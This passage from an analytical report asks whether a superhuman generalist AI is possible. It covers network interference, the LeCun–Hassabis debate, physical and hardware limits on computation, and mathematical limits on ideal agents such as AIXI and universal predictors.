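A hypothetical network has a single parameter, *w*, which is also its answer to every question. The correct answer is 2 for task A and 6 for task B, and the error is the square of the difference between *w* and the correct answer. If engineers train the network on both tasks together, *w* settles at 4 and the error is 4 on each task, an effect called *interference*. If they train it on A first and then *fine-tune* it, or continue training it, on B alone, *w* moves from 2 to 6. The error on B falls to zero, but the error on A rises from zero to 16, an effect called *forgetting*.

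Now suppose the network has *n* parameters. Its answer to task A is the first parameter, and its answer to task B is the sum of them all. Two parameters are enough to eliminate interference, because the values 2 and 4 solve both tasks exactly. Forgetting also shrinks as *n* grows. After learning A, the network answers 2 to both tasks, so its answer to B must rise by 4. Standard training spreads that increase equally across the parameters, so the first parameter moves by only 4/*n*, and the error on A becomes (4/*n*)². This is 4 with two parameters and 0.16 with ten.

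Engineers can remove the remaining forgetting by freezing the first parameter while they train the others, or by mixing examples of A into the new training. Freezing is a simple kind of modularity, because it reserves part of the network for one task. Many large language models use another kind, in which only some parts of the network handle each piece of text. NVIDIA's small model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues regard such designs as an admission that breadth depends on specialisation inside the system. They may be right, but a superhuman generalist can have specialised parts.

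Real networks are far more complicated than this example, and their forgetting may not shrink by the same formula. The example also works only because the network can tell the tasks apart. If A and B had exactly the same input but required different answers, no number of parameters would help. In ordinary work the context usually shows which answer is wanted, so the main effect of interference is probably that a generalist needs a larger network.

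### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis began a public dispute about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because people are specialised. He said people are weak at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect". He distinguished general intelligence from universal intelligence, and argued that it is amazing that people invented chess, science and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. But he accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from.

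That concession removes much of the disagreement. Both men now accept that finite systems specialise, and the remaining question is how much skill a system loses at each task by handling many. LeCun's chess example doesn't suggest that the loss is large. He blames a shortage of memory, which engineers can fix by adding more, and a machine with enough memory to search for chess moves doesn't have to become worse at negotiation. Hassabis's example doesn't settle the question either. Nobody who invented chess also invented the airliner, so the example shows what many different brains achieved over centuries, not what one brain can do.

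Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues also argued in 2026 that planning is intractable in the worst case, so a system that has to plan in any possible environment may need an impossible amount of computation. A specialist avoids the worst cases by restricting itself to a narrow set of environments and goals. This is a good reason not to expect a planner that works in every environment, but a generalist can also use the structure of each problem once it has recognised what kind it is. People do this when they plan a holiday without considering every possible sequence of flights.

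Neither Hassabis nor LeCun has changed his view much. The Decoder reports that Hassabis, speaking at Google's developer conference in 2026, thought AGI possible within five years, while LeCun still held that language models can't learn as children do. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, took a middle position, describing current models as strong at programming and mathematics, with reasoning that keeps getting more general.

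### An experiment with a fixed budget

Researchers could measure how much learning more skills reduces a model's ability at each one by holding constant the factors that vary in existing comparisons. They might choose ten very different skills, such as proving theorems, negotiating, translating poetry and diagnosing illness, and use the same network design and size for every model. They would train one specialist for each skill, a generalist for all ten, and several models that combine two or five skills. Every test would need to be new to the models and hard enough that no model came close to a perfect score.

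The researchers would have to run two versions of the experiment. In the first, every model would receive the same total training, so the generalist would get only a tenth as much on each skill as a specialist. In the second, every model would receive the same training *per skill*, so the generalist would get ten times as much in total. If the generalist fell behind only in the first version, the cause would be less training on each skill, not interference between skills. If it also fell behind in the second, the skills would be interfering with one another inside the network. If it beat the specialists in the second, that would show that learning one skill helps with others.

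Repeating the whole experiment with networks ten and a hundred times larger would show whether the generalist's disadvantage shrinks with size. If it disappeared, that would support those who think one system can combine many skills. If it stayed constant, breadth would have a lasting disadvantage, but a sceptic would still need to show that adding skills keeps the generalist below the best humans in at least one of them, and that larger networks and longer training stop helping.

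The experiment should also include tasks that need several skills at once, such as negotiating a treaty that depends on a disputed engineering calculation. A generalist that was slightly worse than each specialist on separate tests could still do better on these tasks. If it did, ranking systems on one skill at a time would underestimate the benefit of combining skills in one system.

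## What physics and hardware allow

Running that experiment with networks a hundred times larger would take far more energy, hardware and money. Physics sets fixed limits on what any machine can do with a given amount of energy or matter. Present-day chips have much lower limits, which engineers may be able to raise.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information gives off an amount of heat, *Q*, of at least

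*Q* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the lost distinction has to turn up somewhere else, as disorder in the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

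Dividing a machine's power by this minimum gives the most bits it can erase in a second. For a brain's 20 watts, that is about 7 × 10²¹. Cooling the machine doesn't help on Earth. At 3 kelvins, each erasure gives off a hundredth as much heat, but even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the cooling saves.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) uses the same division to argue that a physical agent can't mirror the whole world and has to work with a simplified model of it. That seems right. Li's claim that the heat limit forces this model to consist of discrete symbols, as language and logic do, is much less convincing. If the connections in a brain carry 10¹⁴ signals a second, Landauer's bound leaves room for 70 million erasures per signal, which is too loose a limit to put much constraint on how a brain represents things.

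The bound also applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. XOR outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. A gate that turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *a* XOR *b*) loses no information, because applying it twice restores the original pair. A *reversible computer* would use only gates that lose no information. It would work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to return its working memory to blank. If a calculation produces a million intermediate bits and a 100-bit answer, the machine eventually has to erase 100 bits instead of a million.

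Reversible computing needs extra memory and about twice as many steps, and it is slow because the other losses in a circuit shrink only when each step takes longer. The argument from Landauer's bound in the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* depends on the assumption that reversible computing is impractical. That assumption may hold for a long time, but it concerns engineering and isn't a law of physics. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) extends the bound to other conserved quantities, so that a machine might use up angular momentum instead of giving off heat when it erases information. The underlying theory, from which Fagan also tries to derive gravity, is highly speculative.

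### The most a kilogram of matter could do

Reversible computers still face a speed limit. According to the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level takes at least *h*/4*E* to change into a completely different state, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations a second. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter, whose energy is *E* = *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

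Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of *mc*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. The two limits differ by only a factor of four.

The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *ħ* is *h*/2π. An object with the mass of a brain, 1.4 kilograms, and a radius of 7 centimetres could hold at most 2.5 × 10⁴² bits.

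Nobody expects to build anything close to these limits. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would have to turn all of its mass into energy, and if it filled a litre it would be a ball of radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The limits are useful mainly for assessing Kelly's suspicion that humans might be the ceiling on intelligence, because they show that if anything keeps minds at the human level, it isn't a shortage of physically possible computation.

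### Size and unity

The signal delays inside a data centre become much more serious in a bigger machine. The table shows the minimum time a signal would take to cross machines of different sizes.

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross | Crossings per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 centimetres | 0.5 billionths of a second | 2 billion |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 millionths of a second | 300,000 |
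| 20,000 km (to the far side of the Earth, along the surface) | 67 thousandths of a second | 15 |
| 300 million km (the width of the Earth's orbit) | 17 minutes | 0.001 |

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so real delays are longer.

If every step of a thought needs information from everywhere in the machine, a planet-sized mind can take at most 15 steps a second. A signal crosses a human brain about 50 times as quickly as it would cross this machine, so the machine as a whole would think more slowly than a person. Its parts could instead work separately. A processor in London running at two billion cycles a second could go through 130 million cycles before a signal arrived from New Zealand. Each part could think very fast, but the machine would be more like a civilisation than a person, and its parts would often act on out-of-date information about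 one another.

None of this matters much at modest sizes. Light travels about 375 kilometres in the time a signal takes to cross a brain, so a machine as wide as a small country could still be as unified as a person. Making the machine faster means making it smaller, and then heat becomes a problem. Doubling the width of a cube of processors multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so each square metre has to carry away twice the heat.

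Dividing up the work has limits too, even with instant communication. *Amdahl's law* says that if a fraction *s* of a job has to be done in sequence, *N* processors can speed it up by a factor of at most

1/[*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*].

If 5% of a job has to be done sequentially, a million processors finish it just under 20 times as fast as one. They can do far more work in the same time if there are many separate jobs, but adding processors soon does little to speed up a single long proof. The conflict between size and unity therefore affects what kind of superhuman agent people could build, but it doesn't limit the agent to human level.

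### Whether the brain is already near the limit of efficiency

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, claims that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency. If he's right, engineers can't expect to do the brain's work with much less energy than the brain uses.

At first sight this looks wrong by a factor of many millions, and chips look no better. The figures below are for a brain assumed to have 10¹⁴ connections, each carrying about one signal a second.

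| | Brain | H100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts |
| Basic events per second | 10¹⁴ signals | 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations |
| Energy per event | 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules |
| Multiple of Landauer's minimum | 70 million | 240 million |

But Landauer's minimum is a poor standard for practical machines. In an ordinary circuit, an energy barrier keeps each bit in place, and the chance that heat knocks the bit over it is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier. A barrier of only *kT* ln 2 fails half the time. Cutting failures to one in 10¹⁵ takes a barrier about 50 times as high, and the circuit turns that energy into heat whenever it switches.

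Moving information takes even more energy. A typical wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so sending one bit a millimetre at 0.7 volts takes about 10⁻¹³ joules. That is half of what the brain uses for a whole signal, which often travels further than a millimetre and also does some of the computing when it arrives. The brain therefore looks very efficient among machines that push electric charge along wires, and Cannell's claim is much more reasonable than the comparison with Landauer's minimum suggests.

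The weak point is the word "practical". The energy needed to send a bit along a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a circuit that worked at a tenth of the voltage would use a hundredth of the energy. Present transistors leak too much current for that, but other switches might not. Sending a signal as light through a fibre takes energy to convert it at each end, but very little is lost on the way. Reversible circuits could recover much of the energy that ordinary ones waste. A single signal between neurons involves thousands of ions, more than physics requires, and the cell has to pump them back afterwards.

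Efficiency per signal also differs from efficiency per thought. A person who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper uses about 6,000 joules of brain power, while a chip needs less than a billionth of a joule, so the brain is over a trillion times less efficient at this task. The brain may have a real advantage in seeing and moving, but nobody knows how much energy a better method would save on skills that natural selection did little to improve, such as proving theorems.

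Even if Cannell is completely right, efficiency per watt doesn't limit how many watts a machine can use. A gigawatt is 50 million times the power of a brain, so a machine running on a gigawatt could do the thinking of 50,000 brains even if it needed a thousand times as much energy for the same thinking. Energy wouldn't hold such a machine to the human level, though the extra thinking might increase only the quantity of its work and not its ability, a distinction drawn earlier.

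At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 20-watt brain on electricity would cost about $9 a year. A machine that replaced a worker paid $25 an hour could use 25,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as the worker. Cannell's claim therefore matters more for how cheap AI becomes, and how quickly, than for whether a superhuman generalist is possible.

### How much better chips can get

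Engineers meet obstacles long before they reach the limits of physics. *Moore's law* is the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors a given price buys doubles about every two years. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that the trend has either already stalled or will soon reach fundamental limits, depending on the measure. The forum post *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* says the industry's own roadmap projects a minimum useful transistor size that better manufacturing tools wouldn't change.

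A related trend, called *Dennard scaling*, has ended. A transistor uses roughly *CV*²*f* of power, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the number of times it switches per second. When engineers shrank a transistor to 70% of its width, they could also cut *C* and *V* to 70% and raise *f* by 43%. Each transistor then used about half the power and took up half the area, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter. Sardari, in *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, dates the end of this trend to around 2005, when transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were off. Designers could no longer lower the voltage much, and with *V* fixed, the same shrinkage and speed increase leave each transistor's power unchanged but double the heat from each square millimetre. So manufacturers began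 putting many processors on a chip instead of making a single processor faster.

If one 16-bit operation needs 10,000 erasures, and each takes 50 times Landauer's minimum to be reliable, the operation would use about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The H100 uses about 500 times as much. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, chips would reach this limit in about 15 years. The number of erasures is a guess, and with a tenth as many, the limit would be ten times lower. But the estimate covers only the arithmetic. Sending a 16-bit number one millimetre takes about 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules, more than twice what the H100 uses for an average operation, so a chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times once it has arrived.

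Sardari compares a modern chip to a chef who chops at superhuman speed but has to walk across the street to the pantry for each ingredient. Suppose a language model has 125 billion weights and uses all of them for every word. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 250 gigabytes. If the memory delivers a trillion bytes a second, the chip can read all the weights only four times a second, which limits it to four words a second. Each word takes about 250 billion operations, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do the arithmetic for 4,000 words in that second, but it spends 99.9% of the time waiting for data.

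The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight it loads for all of them. This keeps the chip much busier but doesn't produce any one answer sooner. Memory therefore limits a single long chain of thought more than it limits many copies running in parallel. A builder can also spread the weights over a hundred chips that read their shares at the same time, but the chips then have to wait for one another's results.

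Power and money limit the size of the whole machine. Supplying a gigawatt for a year costs about $440 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and takes roughly 0.03% of the world's electricity. The largest companies can clearly afford one machine of that size. But if the biggest machine grew fourfold a year with no gain in efficiency, in six years it would need more electricity than the world now produces.

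### Dettmers and Fu

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI combines these limits into a case against AGI, complaining that people who predict it ignore "the physical reality of computation". *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a MAD Podcast episode on which he debated the question, lists his main claims: returns are diminishing, moving data between memory and processor is difficult, and GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, "won't improve meaningfully". Sardari reports that Dettmers also considers the transformer, the network design behind most language models, to be already a tight compromise between computing locally and moving information around. If so, a cleverer design can't easily avoid the hardware problem.

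A hypothetical example illustrates his argument about cost. Suppose a model gains 10 points on some test for each tenfold increase in computing. If the price of computing falls 1.5-fold a year, a developer with a constant budget gets ten times as much computing, and so 10 more points, every 5.7 years. If the price stops falling, each additional 10 points takes a budget ten times larger. A gain of 30 points then takes a thousand times the original budget, and progress stops when the developer can't afford the next increase.

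Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego and the company Together AI, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often perform only about 20% of the operations their chips could, and models answering users often perform less than 10%. He adds that today's models were trained on old hardware, so they don't yet show the effect of newer chips or of clusters with more than 100,000 of them.

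Fu is right that chips are used wastefully, but reducing that waste can only drive progress for a while. Perfect use of the chips would allow five times as much training computation, about the same gain as four years of prices falling 1.5-fold a year. After that, Dettmers's problem returns. Models also lag behind the hardware, but catching up would only delay the end of progress. Fu shows that hardware wasn't about to stop AI in 2025, but this doesn't answer Dettmers's claim, which is about where the trend finally leads.

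The evidence from 2026 supports both of them. On Dettmers's side, *The Reticle Limit* (Anderson, 2026) reduces a marketed 30-fold improvement between generations of AI chips to about 18-fold by removing an accounting trick that works only once. It puts the real hardware improvement at 47%, or about 21% a year if a generation lasts two years. The title refers to the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's latest gaming chip already covers roughly 750, so there is little left to gain from making single chips bigger.

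Supply is also tight. PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (February 2026) reported a shortage of memory chips and said that TSMC, which makes over 90% of the most advanced processors, seemed close to full capacity. It quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, who guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day. He can't have meant this as a lasting trend, because even 1% a day would multiply the gap by about 38 in a year.

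The best new evidence for Fu comes from Dettmers himself. In September, *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) announced software that stores a model's weights in 1.5 bits each instead of 16. A model with 125 billion weights then takes up about 23 gigabytes and fits on one 24-gigabyte desktop graphics card. His lab also left an AI agent to improve the low-level code for Apple machines on its own, and a smaller model ended up producing 450 tokens a second. Dettmers made these claims about his own software before its release. They also concern running models, not training them, and a cut from 16 bits to 1.5 can be made only once. Still, a tenfold saving in memory on unchanged hardware is a large gain for a field that is supposedly running out of room to improve.

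Another objection, from a reader of Dettmers's 2025 essay, is that it ignores analogue chips, which might be orders of magnitude more efficient. Some of these chips are built from memristors, components whose electrical resistance serves as memory. Another reader argued that the brain manages without error-free memory or great numerical accuracy. The 1.5-bit weights suggest that AI models can do without much of that accuracy too. This is encouraging for analogue hardware, though few of the many promises of this kind have led to products.

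Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from rising investment and 3-fold from better algorithms. Together these multiply what developers can do by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If hardware stopped improving and the other two continued, the figure would be 7.5. Of those two, investment is less reliable, since $100 billion growing 2.5-fold a year would exceed world economic output within eight years. If hardware and investment were both flat, better algorithms alone would still give a factor of about 59,000 in ten years if they kept improving at the same pace, though cheaper computing helps researchers find them.

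Dettmers may well be right that chips are approaching a plateau. His conclusion that AGI will not happen also requires that the plateau comes before AGI and that no improvement in software or change of hardware compensates for it. Even then, he would have shown only that AGI is unaffordable with foreseeable technology, not that it is physically impossible.

### Which claims the limits affect

| Limit | Superhuman generalist | Best possible agent for given resources | Perfect agent |
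|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, Margolus-Levitin, Bremermann | Far above human needs | Caps its computing | Rules out unlimited computing |
| Bekenstein | Far above human needs | Caps its memory and helps show that it exists | Rules out unlimited memory |
| Speed of light | Limits how large a unified one can be | Makes size compete with speed | Rules out up-to-date knowledge of distant places |
| Chips, power and cost | Could delay it or price it out of reach | Affect only whether anyone can build it | Irrelevant, since physics already rules it out |

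The Bekenstein bound extends the earlier counting argument for a best possible agent from digital computers to any arrangement of matter. If a sphere of fixed size and energy has only finitely many fully distinguishable states, there must be a best design. Quantum physics allows infinitely many blends of those states, but the average score changes smoothly from one blend to another over a closed and bounded range, so some blend has the highest average score. A best arrangement of matter therefore exists for any stated set of tasks and time limit, provided that the bound holds for every possible machine. Proving that this arrangement exists doesn't provide a way to find it.

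Even a perfect agent could not solve a game with rules as simple as Go's by brute force. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Lloyd's kilogram of matter, checking one position per operation, would need about 4 × 10¹¹⁹ seconds to go through them, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A shortcut to perfect play may exist, since a machine can often solve a problem without examining every case, but whether one does is a mathematical question that better hardware cannot answer.

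## What mathematics forbids a perfect agent

Some limits would hold even for a machine with unlimited hardware. Mathematicians can prove several of them because they have an exact definition of the most intelligent agent possible. The definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this phrase into a formula.

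An *environment* is anything that answers each of an agent's actions with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but this may mean winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another. No environment pays out more than 1 in total. The intelligence of an agent π is then

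Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

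Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. The measure also favours breadth, so Deep Blue, the IBM computer that only played chess, scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats them.

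AIXI, the ideal agent described at the start of this report, has the highest possible score. It gives more weight to environments that are simple and that predicted what it has seen so far, and it takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward. Suppose two environments remain, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. Going left earns a reward of 0.4 in the first and 1 in the second, while going right earns 0.6 in the first and nothing in the second. The expected reward is 0.55 for left and 0.45 for right, so AIXI goes left.

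### What AIXI cannot do

No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI's weights depend on the complexity of strings of symbols, which no program can compute in general. To find a string's complexity, a machine would need to find the shortest program that produces it. Once it had one program that worked, it could run all the shorter ones and wait, but some of them never finish, and no general method can identify those in advance. The machine therefore often can't rule out that a shorter program, still running, will eventually produce the string. Legg and Hutter add that even if someone supplied the complexities, working out the expected rewards would be infeasible.

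Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. In their version of the measure, distant rewards count for very little, so an agent can score almost as well by looking up AIXI's early moves in a table. But the proof doesn't specify which moves to put in the table. The table would also be enormous, because it needs an entry for every history the agent might meet. If the environment can respond in only two ways at each step, a table for 100 steps has about 10³⁰ entries.

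AIXI is also best only on average. In the example above, an agent that always goes right does better in the more likely of the two environments. In a more alarming case from Legg and Hutter, a man offers you 20 ten-dollar notes, one at a time. You keep each note if you say "yes" and lose it if you say "no", so by the thirteenth note you have learned to say "yes". But anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note gets shot. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the more intelligent answer, because the player had no reason to expect the shooting.

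No design can make an agent perfect in every environment. One environment might give the full reward if the first move is left and nothing if it is right, while another does the reverse. An agent has to move before it can tell them apart, so it can't be perfect in both. The no-free-lunch theorems establish a similar limit.

Leike and Hutter use the same idea to prove that every policy, or rule for choosing actions, is on the Pareto front if all computable environments count, even a policy of doing nothing. If a rival does better than a policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point in some history. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then gives the first policy reward for ever and the rival none. The rival does worse there, so it can't push the first policy off the Pareto front.

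Kelly's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension is therefore true but nearly useless, at least when the dimensions include every conceivable task, since even a human doesn't outperform a stone at all of them. Trade-offs become informative only when we restrict the tasks to ones that matter.

AIXI's third defect is that it can't represent itself as part of the world it acts on. It considers only computable environments, but a full description of a world containing AIXI would have to include AIXI, which isn't computable. The true description of such a world is therefore missing from its hypotheses. AIXI may learn that a certain action ends all reward, but it can't represent the reason, which is that the action destroys the machine it runs on. Two AIXIs playing against each other would each wrongly model the other as computable. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and others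 extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environments and reason about worlds containing other agents like themselves.

### The best agent depends on the measuring machine

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, a universal computer that can simulate any other. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. This is harmless for many purposes, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold, and Leike and Hutter show that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI act foolishly.

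"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" starts with an arbitrary computable policy, which it compares to a dogmatic ideology. It then builds a reference machine on which one environment has a very short description. That environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but a single deviation sends the agent to what the paper calls "hell", where it never receives any reward again.

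Suppose the machine is tuned so that AIXI gives hell odds of 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Disobeying the ideology then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, because it brings a reward only if hell isn't real. If obeying has an expected reward of even 0.02, AIXI obeys. It never discovers its mistake, because a world with hell and a world without it look identical until AIXI disobeys. If the ideology is a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, this AIXI is right a third of the time, less often than if it guessed by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

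The choice of reference machine can also distort the ranking of agents. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a reference machine that prevents AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI, from acting at all.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to dismiss such a machine as one that nobody would choose. Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the ranking could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Requiring the machines to imitate each other with short programs would not exclude the dogmatic machine in the example above, because it needs only seven extra bits to imitate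 the ordinary one.

Another repair is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp whose average shortfall eventually shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. But it has to try actions it knows will very probably be disastrous. Eliminating the shortfall is also a weak success, because an agent that falls into an inescapable pit is then performing as well as any agent could there.

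*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging agents across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that no test can compute the score exactly, so any usable test has to approximate it.

So "the most intelligent possible agent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the weights. The meaning of "superhuman generalist" doesn't depend on that choice, because a machine that beats the best people in every domain outscores them under any weighting.

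### Why there is no best predictor

Legg also looked for a simple, computable program that could learn to predict anything. In Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the predictor has to guess each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s before it appears. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For every computable predictor, some computable sequence makes it wrong every time. We can build that sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the symbols so far and adding the opposite of its guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence starts with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 and the next symbol is 0. Repeating these steps gives 101010…, a pattern that is easy to continue. Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the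 sequence can always take whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does hardly better than chance.

The program for this sequence consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. A simple predictor therefore always fails on some simple sequence. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* or more. A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, a million random symbols followed by endless 0s form a complex sequence, but a program that always guesses 0 is right about every symbol after the first million.

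There is therefore no best computable predictor. Anyone can improve any predictor by adding its nemesis as a special case. The new version predicts the nemesis for as long as the symbols match it and otherwise does what the old version did. It can learn everything the old one could, as well as the nemesis, but it has a nemesis of its own. This process can be repeated without end, though a machine with limited storage can run only finitely many of these programs.

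This counts against the hope that a page of elegant code could be a universal mind. It doesn't stop engineers from building complex predictors, because they don't have to write them by hand. The model with 125 billion weights in the previous section takes up two trillion bits, and training sets them all. But Legg finds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors, so people might build an extremely powerful one without being able to prove how powerful it is.

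### Devices that predict one another

The nemesis sequence works because something in the world reacts to the prediction. David Wolpert, one of the discoverers of the no-free-lunch theorems, extended this idea from programs to physical devices. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force and the position of everything in nature, and so knows the whole future. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, even about a universe without quantum effects or chaos.

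A device in Wolpert's theory has a set-up, which includes the question it is asked, and answers yes or no. It *infers* a fact about the universe if, for each possible value of that fact, some set-up makes it answer correctly whether the fact has that value. Every device fails to infer some fact. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to turn on if the device answers "no" and stay off if it answers "yes", then asks the device whether the lamp will be on. Either answer will be wrong. More knowledge or speed wouldn't help the device, though an outsider who watches it can answer easily.

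Wolpert also proves that two devices that can be set up independently can't both infer each other's answers. Suppose Ann has to say whether Ben will answer "yes", and Ben has to say whether Ann will answer "no". If Ann says "yes", she is right only if Ben says "yes", but then Ben is wrong. If Ann says "no", she is right only if Ben says "no", and again Ben is wrong. So at least one of them must be wrong, however clever they are.

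According to Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, results like these would hold even if agents could send signals faster than light or compute things that no ordinary computer can, and they don't require a device to be able to refer to itself. Wolpert also proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", his term for a device that resembles a universal computer. Even a single such device would still be wrong about its own lamp.

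The theorems rule out omniscience but still allow most useful prediction. A machine playing poker against an equal can't be certain of its opponent's every move, but it can predict a human's moves well enough to win. Two superhuman machines might therefore fail to predict each other even though both predict people well.

### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

Much of the world is hard to predict even when nothing reacts to the forecast. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every day and the first measurement is accurate enough for a ten-day forecast. Making that measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A billionfold improvement adds about 30 days. Predicting a year ahead would require measurements accurate to about 110 digits.

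No such measurements exist. According to Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for AI Impacts, the most precise measurement ever made, of a magnetic property of the electron, has nine significant digits. They add that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, because historical averages for the place are then more accurate. Better instruments and theories would help a little, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum error at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify that error enough to affect large objects surprisingly soon. Even unlimited intelligence couldn't recover the missing information, because nobody could have measured it.

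Forecasters can often still predict averages. They can't tell whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they know that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably, though a superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed.

Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether atomic-scale differences in a whole brain grow into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important parts of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle, which would make people harder to manipulate. This seems right when a manipulator's plan depends on a person's exact words next month, but unpredictability offers less protection against someone who watches each response and adjusts, as con artists do. Chaos might also make brains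 much harder to emulate, because a simplified model of a neuron may leave out details that matter. That would weaken Chalmers's brain-simulation argument for human-level AI, but not his argument from evolution.

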